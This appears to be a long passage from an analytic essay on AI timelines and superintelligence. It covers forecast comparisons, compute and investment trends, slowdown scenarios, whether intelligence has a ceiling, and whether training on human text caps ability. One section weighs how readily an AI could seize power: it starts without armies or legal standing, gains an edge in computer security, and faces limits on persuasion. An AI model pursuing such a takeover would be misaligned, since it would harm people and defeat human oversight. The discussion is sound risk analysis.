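The last two rows come from one survey. Machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to automate every occupation, so the two dates should be close, yet the researchers' answers were 69 years apart. The wording of a question can therefore change a forecast by more than the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's.

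Definitions explain much less of the gap between those two groups, which mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, more capable than the institute's AGI. The institute adds a cost limit and waits for its panel to agree, but these conditions would hardly add twenty years. The survey also closed six months before METR's assessment, so some of its respondents would presumably give earlier dates now.

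Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the institute's panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

None of the events in the table is AGI as defined here. AGI requires matching the median human, which is easier than beating the 90th percentile in every office profession, so anyone who accepts the institute's dates should expect AGI before 2050.

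### How earlier forecasts fared

People have a long record of predicting AI advances too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Researchers' forecasts barely changed for years and then shifted suddenly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2058, and a new group surveyed in 2019 gave 2060. Those who answered both surveys moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

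Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected less, but AI reached 94% by September.

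Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

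AI also came close to one of the panel's forecasts more than seven months early. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, though the gap was smaller than many critics expected. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Some of the scenario's other predictions failed. For example, it expected China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*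 counts as a miss.

The same group's dates have also changed a lot. Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, and ten months later he and his colleagues gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but dates that move this much in a year should be given wide margins of error.

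If a forecaster has repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, it is reasonable to expect AGI earlier than they predict, though how much earlier is less clear. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Since AI has beaten benchmark forecasts without transforming the economy ahead of schedule, a benchmark that saturates three years early is not a reason to expect AGI three years sooner.

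### The growth of effective compute

Genewein and colleagues break the growth in effective compute into three yearly factors:

- **Hardware, 1.5.** The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about half each year for six decades.
- **Investment, 2.5.** Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade.
- **Algorithms, 3.** Reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third as much computing power each year.

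Together, the three yearly growth factors multiply to 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten. Hardware and investment alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year. Over three years, it would grow about 1,400-fold on present trends and 91-fold with flat investment.

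The loss is smaller than it looks if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. The AI Futures Model makes this assumption for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is rising at 15 points a year according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. With flat investment, capability would then rise at log 4.5 / log 11.25, or 62%, of its present rate. The last column below applies the same calculation to a forecast of AGI in six years if present trends continue.

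| What happens | Growth per year | Growth over three years | Index points per year | Six-year wait becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present trends continue | 11.25 | 1,400 | 15 | 6 years |
| Investment stays flat | 4.5 | 91 | 9 | 10 years |
| Investment stays flat and the algorithm factor falls to 2 | 3 | 27 | 7 | 13 years |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 36 years |

An investment freeze alone would delay AGI by about four years in this example. For the delay to last decades, algorithmic progress would also have to nearly stop, or AGI would have to be much further away to begin with.

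The logarithmic rule is only an approximation. Genewein and colleagues think capability could grow anywhere between linearly and exponentially as effective compute grows exponentially, and they note that the rules relating computing power to performance sometimes fail to hold. The calculation also leaves out abilities that more computing power would not supply, such as good judgment on open-ended work, if current training methods can't teach it.

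### Money, chips and power

Investment is the factor most certain to slow. A budget of half a trillion dollars a year, growing 2.5-fold annually, would exceed the output of the United States in about four and a half years. Total capital spending by the largest technology firms already grows more slowly than that. It more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British government report, and an exact doubling would be about 1.4-fold a year. The total includes much besides AI, so spending on AI hardware probably grew faster.

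Whether investors keep paying depends largely on revenue. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, ahead of the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that revenue at the leading AI company has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the capabilities index. As long as that relationship holds, revenue from better models will pay for much of the next round of chips. The relationship could fail even while the models improve, for example if competition drives prices down.

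Chip sales reflect both how much companies spend and how much computing power they get for it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is slower than the 3.75-fold annual growth implied by the DeepMind factors for hardware and investment. At the 2.5-fold rate, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, or about 420-fold over three years, and progress runs at 83% of the speed in the table's first row. Developers can make up some of the difference for a while by giving their largest training runs a bigger share of the chips.

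The chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch estimates that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. In November the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice what they used in 2025. It named grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth.

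Electricity use that doubles in five years grows only about 15% a year. Computing power can grow much faster than that, because newer chips do more computing per watt and AI takes a growing share of data centers' electricity. But these two effects probably can't sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power to 2030 if electricity use grows as slowly as the agency projects. If they can't, either the projection is too low or growth in computing power will slow before then. The agency expects AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase in electricity use, so computing power for AI would keep growing even if its projection is right.

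### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

Genewein and colleagues use 3 for the algorithm factor because that rate held for a decade, but they cite newer work that puts it at about 6. At that rate, effective compute would grow ninefold a year even if investment stayed flat.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shared the company's record of pretraining loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions, which pretraining reduces) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which he attributed to rapid algorithmic progress. A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and that the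 largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from there, they would have been close to 2 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that and were still far better than GPT-4. A shortage of chips therefore looks like less of a threat to progress than it did when outsiders assumed much larger runs.

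Some of the improvement came after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much.

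Gains from better algorithms may depend on computing power too. Researchers find better methods by training many trial models, and the threefold yearly gains came in a decade when the supply of chips for those trials was growing quickly. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli argues that growth in computing power for experiments may explain about as much of Anthropic's recent acceleration as help from AI does. In a model he borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast if everything else stays fixed.

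If this is right, flat investment would slow algorithmic progress too, and 91-fold growth over three years is too optimistic. The table's third row allows for this by cutting the factor from 3 to 2, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. The slowdown would probably appear slowly, because a company that spends the same amount each year keeps adding chips to those it already owns and can move some of them from serving customers to research.

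### Scenarios in which progress slows or stalls

Governments have started to plan for slower AI progress as well as faster. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, sets out four possible paths to 2030 in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (February 2026). In one, "progress stalls", capabilities stop improving much, and in another, "progress slows", they keep improving but at a lower rate.

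A delay in AGI and a stall short of superintelligence would probably have different causes. Flat spending, late grid connections or a shortage of memory chips would each be enough to slow progress. A stall by 2030 would take more, because better chips and algorithms would keep adding effective compute after investment leveled off. Either nearly all the growth from investment, chips and algorithms would have to end at once, or present methods would have to reach a point where more effective compute hardly helps. A shortage of new human text could contribute to such diminishing returns.

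The Government Office for Science describes five scenarios on three paths but doesn't estimate how likely each is. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in some domains. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The middle path would produce AGI, in the sense used here, by 2030 without any acceleration.

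If AI progress slows, the amount of disruption could still vary, and the office describes two scenarios. In "Slow Burn", few organizations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", AI's abilities are similarly limited, but organizations adopt it much more widely, many workers lose their jobs, and security measures struggle. The office also expects that companies would keep getting more out of AI after a marked slowdown by finding better ways to build it into products.

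So far, 2026 fits neither of the OECD's slower paths. Since GPT-5, the best score on Epoch's index has risen faster than the 15 points a year in the AI Futures Model. The "progress slows" path comes closer to fitting open-ended work, where the best models still fall short of what Epoch expects from its staff. A general slowdown would probably appear in chip sales before it appeared in the index, because developers have to install the chips and train a model on them before anyone can test it.

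## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

A shortage of money or chips would only delay superintelligence. A ceiling on intelligence near the human level would rule it out, however much developers spent and however long they tried. Skeptics who expect such a ceiling tend to run three claims together, all of which appear in *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*:

- "More intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning.
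- Intelligence has a maximum, and humans nearly reach it.
- Intelligence can rise much further, but the extra intelligence brings little extra power to act.

These claims are not all consistent. Intelligence can't have a maximum unless some minds have more of it than others, so a skeptic who relies on a maximum has to accept that comparing minds by intelligence is meaningful.

### Whether "more intelligent than humans" means anything

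People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor of intelligence, *g*. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) considers the objection that machines have no such factor. There may be many ways to rate a mind, none of which better deserves to be called "intelligence" than the rest. Even if *g* is real in people, the correlations behind it may not hold in machines. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster can't write a sentence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that improving separate abilities may not increase overall intelligence.

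Chalmers shows that the argument for superintelligence doesn't need the word "intelligence". People care about particular capacities, such as doing science or making weapons, and we can compare two systems on each of these separately. Whether the capacities rise together is then a factual question, which he leaves open.

The definition of superintelligence used here avoids the problem in a similar way. A system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually all tasks ranks above them under nearly any weighting of the tasks, so nobody has to agree on the weights. The weights matter only for systems that, like today's models, are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

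The philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply doesn't need a common scale either. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report it, he imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human but a trillion times faster, so it would get through about 32,000 years of thinking in one second. Even if a critic followed Chalmers in separating speed from intelligence, this being would still be a superintelligence if its speed let it outperform groups of experts. It might not, because some problems may need thoughts that a human mind never has, just as a dog with a much faster brain still wouldn't do algebra. But human thinking, given enough time, has produced all of science, so a sped-up human could presumably get far beyond what one person manages in a lifetime.

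### The Legg–Hutter measure

A more ambitious reply is to construct a common scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game or a job. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

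where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

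Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, a principle called Occam's razor. A sensible person who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

On this scale Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below a very simple program that mostly repeats whatever has earned rewards before. Deep Blue can play only chess, which is one environment with a small weight. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms get closer to it as computing power grows, though the brute-force versions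 need enormous increases for small gains.

The measure gives "more intelligent than" an exact meaning that does not mention humans, which answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't establish that this is the right meaning. The complexity of an environment depends on the programming language used to describe it (technically, the choice of reference machine). Legg and Hutter expected reasonable choices to make little difference. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can completely change an agent's score. They constructed weightings that favor a world in which the agent never gets another reward once it departs from some chosen way of acting. A suitable weighting can give almost any agent a computer can run a score close to the maximum, and can give the original AIXI a score close to the minimum. These weightings are contrived,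 but nobody has found an accepted way to exclude them.

The emphasis on simple environments is a problem even with an ordinary programming language. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the few below that level almost completely determine the score. Describing the job of running a company would take far more than 100 bits, so skill at it would hardly count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

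Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the definition is hard to turn into a practical test. The measure therefore can't show how far people are from the maximum. It also ignores how much computing a system needs, because Legg and Hutter did not regard efficiency as part of intelligence. AI could still stall because better systems cost more than anyone can pay.

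The objection does include a factual prediction that gains in one ability won't carry over to others. This has some support, since current models have improved much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. Chalmers suggests that narrow gains could still matter, because a system that is good at designing AI but poor at some other task might be able to design a second system that is good at it.

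### Whether humans are near the maximum

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach, or nearly reach, the highest possible intelligence. Biology supports his view, because many limits on the human brain come from the body. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain runs on about 20 watts, already about a fifth of the energy an adult body uses at rest. Signals travel at about 120 meters per second along the fastest nerve fibers and more slowly along most others. A scientist spends two decades learning what earlier people already knew, then has perhaps forty productive years.

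Most of these limits do not apply to digital systems. The right-hand column below draws on a list by Genewein and colleagues, who expect the advantages to grow with computing power.

| | Human brain | Digital system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | More or faster chips speed up its thinking |
| Reading | Hours for one book | Several books in seconds |
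| Memory | A handful of items in mind at once | Far larger working memory, and room to memorize much of the internet |
| Copying | Each person has to learn from the beginning | Exact copies, including everything the original has learned |
| Sharing lessons | Speech and writing | Identical copies can combine the changes that learning makes to their weights |
| Lifespan | Decades | Can move to a new computer or restart from a backup |

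Faster hardware doesn't guarantee better thinking. Current models have read far more than any person could, yet they still show poor judgment in open-ended research. Genewein and colleagues also describe an argument by N. Lawrence that slow communication forces people to compress what they know into deep concepts, which a machine with fast inputs and outputs may never need to form. Brains may also be more energy-efficient, since analog computation can in principle use less energy than digital. Even so, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together.

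The known physical limits on computation are far above what the brain achieves. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, but a common one is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is seven million times lower. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the computer could do 7,000 times as many operations as the brain. The limit on signal speed is the speed of light, which is about 2.5 million times the speed of the fastest nerve signals.

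Mathematics also sets limits, but chess shows that they need not be near the human level. Perfect play is infeasible because chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to check them all. Yet programs play far better than any human while checking only a tiny fraction of these positions. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player in history, peaked at a rating of 2882, while rating lists for chess programs put the best at around 3600. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 700 points would mean that Carlsen could expect about two points from a hundred games.

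Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general at all. They say people are good at the tasks that mattered in their evolution and feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected the idea when LeCun put it forward in public. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis answered that brains are general because they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

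Neither side's argument supports a ceiling at the human level. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, humans are one specialized kind of mind, and far more capable minds are possible. On Hassabis's account, people are limited by time and memory, and engineers can give computers more of both. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system can be best at everything, because a system that spreads its resources over many tasks will tend to lose to one that concentrates on a few. But a collection of specialized systems that divided the work could still qualify as a superintelligence.

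At least one supposed limit on computation has also turned out to be wrong. Computer scientists widely assumed that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. AI systems refuted this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Other limits are proven theorems, such as the theorem that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. But these theorems don't put the limit at the human level, and many of them concern only the worst case. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well in practice where exact ones would take too long.

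Some tasks, unlike chess, leave little or no room to outperform the best humans. Any adult can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a superintelligence could then only draw against them. Checkers is harder, but its greatest champion, Marion Tinsley, lost only a handful of games in about forty years, so the best human play was already close to perfect. A skeptic of superintelligence would need to argue that science, engineering and politics resemble checkers more than chess.

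A skeptic could also say that humans are at a local maximum, where every small change makes a mind worse even though much better minds are possible. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that some path upward probably exists. Designers can also jump straight to a very different design, whereas evolution has to proceed in small steps.

### How much power more intelligence brings

*Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments* includes a reason to doubt that extra intelligence brings much power: the most intelligent people are not the most powerful. But people differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees now depend on human decisions for their survival. This comparison is not decisive, because humans owe much of their power to knowledge that earlier generations built up, and a person alone in a forest has little advantage over a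 chimpanzee. AI systems already have much of that knowledge, so the question is how much more they could do with it.

Extra intelligence brings small returns in forecasting chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. The weather is harder still because the smallest disturbances grow fastest, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. A smarter forecaster can make better use of the data but can't recover details that no instrument recorded. Economies and societies may be similarly hard to predict. However, an AI doesn't have to see far ahead to influence events, just as a driver who can't predict the traffic in an hour can still cross a city by reacting to each delay.

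Opponents can also limit the returns to intelligence. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will break even on average against even the smartest opponent. In chess, a grandmaster who starts a slow game a queen ahead should beat the best program, so a large enough advantage in resources can make up for less skill. An AI trying to seize power would begin without an army or legal rights, and would face governments that have armies and make the laws.

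But real conflicts leave more room for surprise than board games do, because one side can find a weakness the other doesn't know about. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. Programmers had examined that code for more than thirty years, so more intelligence, or at least more tireless attention, seems to help a lot in computer security. It is much less certain to help in persuasion. A person can refuse to listen or check with someone they trust, and the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what can be done with an unwilling listener.

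Genewein and colleagues point out that when a computer can't simulate something precisely enough, such as a living organism or a society, researchers have to run experiments and wait for events to happen in real time. Historically, roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials has succeeded. If a more intelligent system chose drugs well enough that half succeeded, a company would need to test two drugs per success instead of ten. Trial costs per successful drug would fall by about 80%, but a trial that measures survival after five years would still take five years.

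Better reasoning can also get more out of past experiments. Einstein developed general relativity largely from facts physicists already had, and it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit known since 1859. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes the shape of a protein that might have taken a laboratory months to determine. It learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting, so its success depended on their work as well as on better methods.

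The clearest evidence of large returns comes from mathematics and software, where a system needs few new facts about the world and a computer can often check the result. Genewein and colleagues list several achievements from 2026. AI proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time, and it ported a 500,000-line program to a new programming language in less than two weeks. In November AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that a proof checker has certified the proof and specialists have gone through and understood it. Human experts had worked on the mathematical problems for years, so they had not exhausted what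 reasoning could achieve there. Still, the systems that produced these results used a great deal of computing power and remain worse than people at some tasks. We can't infer from their results how much a far more intelligent system would add.

The doom argument depends on how much additional intelligence improves the abilities a takeover would require. It seems to help a lot with breaking into computers. But producing weapons or machines also takes time and materials, and winning people's cooperation depends on choices that an AI might not control. These obstacles are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could take over within days of its creation, but weaker reasons to think it would fail if it had years.

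## Whether human text limits a model to human ability

Even if minds far beyond the human level are possible, present methods may not lead to them. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and many skeptics conclude that the models can't end up much more able than those people. This imitation argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train a language model to reproduce human text.
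2. Reproducing a text perfectly takes no more ability than its writer had.
3. Therefore, training cannot push the model past the people who wrote the text.

The best version of the argument for a limit is that pretraining penalizes a model for doing better than people. If most people who write about a puzzle get it wrong, a model that predicts the right answer gets a larger penalty than one that predicts the usual mistake. A skeptic can accept that models generalize to questions that appear nowhere in their training text, since an answer that looks new may only be a blend of old ones. *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model that infers which kind of person wrote its prompt and then imitates that person. On an unfamiliar prompt, it would mix several people together, and its output would still look like a typical human's.

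Some early evidence seemed to support this limit. In a 2023 study that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, people and five language models had to choose a tool for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is more similar to a compass, but a teapot with a round bottom can be used to trace a circle, and most people chose the teapot. The models did about as well as people at picking the most similar tool but worse at picking one that would work. AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 make it hard to maintain that AI never innovates, but the systems that produced them had much more than pretraining, so the proofs don't settle what a model can learn from human text alone.

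The first premise is true only of pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards success, whether or not the answer resembles anything a person wrote. The imitation argument therefore implies a stall only if superhuman abilities have to come from pretraining. But the second premise is doubtful even for pretraining.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The second premise treats two tasks as one: writing a kind of text, and predicting the exact words someone else wrote. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, illustrates the difference with a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can write "8,633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that processes the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer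 can still write the line easily, but no known method can factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

Much ordinary text has the same feature, because it records what happened in the world. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a medical report. A patient becomes confused and develops tremors, and the report describes the ammonia level in the blood as "elevated" or "normal". The model has to predict the laboratory result that the doctor only had to copy down. If the word is "normal" and the model gave it a probability of 20%, the penalty is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. At 70%, the penalty would have been about 0.4. Training therefore favors anything that helps the model predict which patients have high ammonia, even after the model has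 become better at this than the doctor.

The results section of a scientific paper works the same way, since the researchers could not have written it before they ran the experiment. So do lists of share prices. The web also contains many games between chess programs that no human could beat. A person may have posted the moves, but predicting them well requires far more chess skill than that person has.

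*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never discovered the laws behind them. A model that had to predict each position of Mars in his journal would do better if it worked out those laws.

Greater ability can also help a model predict human mistakes. To predict which wrong answer a student will give to an algebra problem, it helps to know the right answer and the misunderstanding behind the mistake. This weakens the best version of the imitation argument. Pretraining teaches a model to expect the student's mistake, but a model that predicts mistakes well may understand the subject better than the student.

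However, that understanding might not show in what the model writes. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, compares two prompts for a model that has learned to predict the planets better than any astronomer. If a user asks where Venus will be on June 16, the model should predict an astronomer's answer, errors included. If the prompt instead begins a record of what someone saw on June 16, the model should predict where Venus really was. So a model could have abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked, but that ordinary questions don't bring out. Eliciting them might take careful prompts or further training.

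These examples show that the training target isn't capped at human ability, but not that training gets anywhere near it. Yudkowsky accepts that language models won't learn to factor large numbers this way. Several commenters on the post made the same distinction. A perfect score may require enormous ability, but a real model has limited size and training and may fall far short of that score. Some of the target is also out of reach for any mind, because nobody can predict a truly random number.

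Training on human text can reward superhuman skill very weakly. Suppose, for illustration, that one word in a million depends on a medical insight that no doctor has, and that knowing it would cut the model's penalty on that word from 1.6 to 0.4. The average penalty over all words would fall by only 0.0000012. Predicting everyday phrases slightly better would reduce the average far more, so a model of limited size will learn the phrases first. It may learn the insight only if the insight also helps it predict many other words.

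Researchers have tested something like Brahe's case. If Anyone Builds It cites studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Apparently, a model can learn to predict such paths well through shortcuts that don't work on other problems. If Anyone Builds It concludes that predicting human text is enough in principle for a model to surpass people, but leaves open whether present designs and data are enough in practice.

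Training a system to predict words also does not show that it can do nothing else, because it may learn other abilities in order to predict well. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are predictors in the same sense, since the human brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. People can nevertheless do other things, such as prove theorems.

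### A model can cancel its teachers' errors

A model can also outperform its teachers without knowing anything they don't. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one of the experts.

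The majority vote improves accuracy only if the experts make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right no more often than any one of them.

| Three experts | How often the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| Each right 70% of the time, independent errors | 78.4% |
| Each right 70%, but on half the questions all three give the same answer | 74.2% |
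| Each right 70%, always the same answer | 70% |
| Each right 40%, independent errors | 35.2% |

As the last row shows, a vote makes things worse when the experts are more often wrong than right.

A language model can hold such a vote through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as it predicts people would. At a lower temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If 70% of people would give the right answer and 30% the wrong one, the model gives the right answer 70% of the time at *T* = 1, about 84% at *T* = 0.5, and nearly always as *T* approaches zero.

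Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models, with 50 million weights each, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games from January to October 2023. They never gave the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

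At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. With a gap of 450 points, the model trained on players up to 1000 could expect to score about 93 points in a hundred games against the best players it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared. The researchers had proved that this should happen in a simplified setting, where the model's average score is the average of its teachers' scores and so can't be higher than the best teacher's.

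Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game, where weak players tend to blunder in different ways but the most popular move is good. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points across all positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The moves in the higher-rated games were also less varied, so a vote among them could cancel fewer errors. All these ratings are far below those of strong human players, and even further below those of the best chess programs. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert's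 ability.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, replaced chess players with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Experts who are usually wrong drag the vote down in the table above, but they didn't here because each question had many possible answers. About 20 of the experts agreed on the right one, while the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones.

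Real writers often make the same errors. They repeat popular misconceptions, and scientists trained in the same tradition can all overlook the same possibility. On such questions, a vote makes the model more consistently wrong. This limits how much canceling errors can help research, where the most valuable discoveries often contradict what nearly every expert believes.

### One model can combine many specialists

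A third way for a model to outperform the people it learned from works even when most of them are wrong. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts typical answers will reply to a question about water like a hydrologist and to one about insects like an entomologist. Cunningham notes that it will also reply to a question about astrology like an astrologer.

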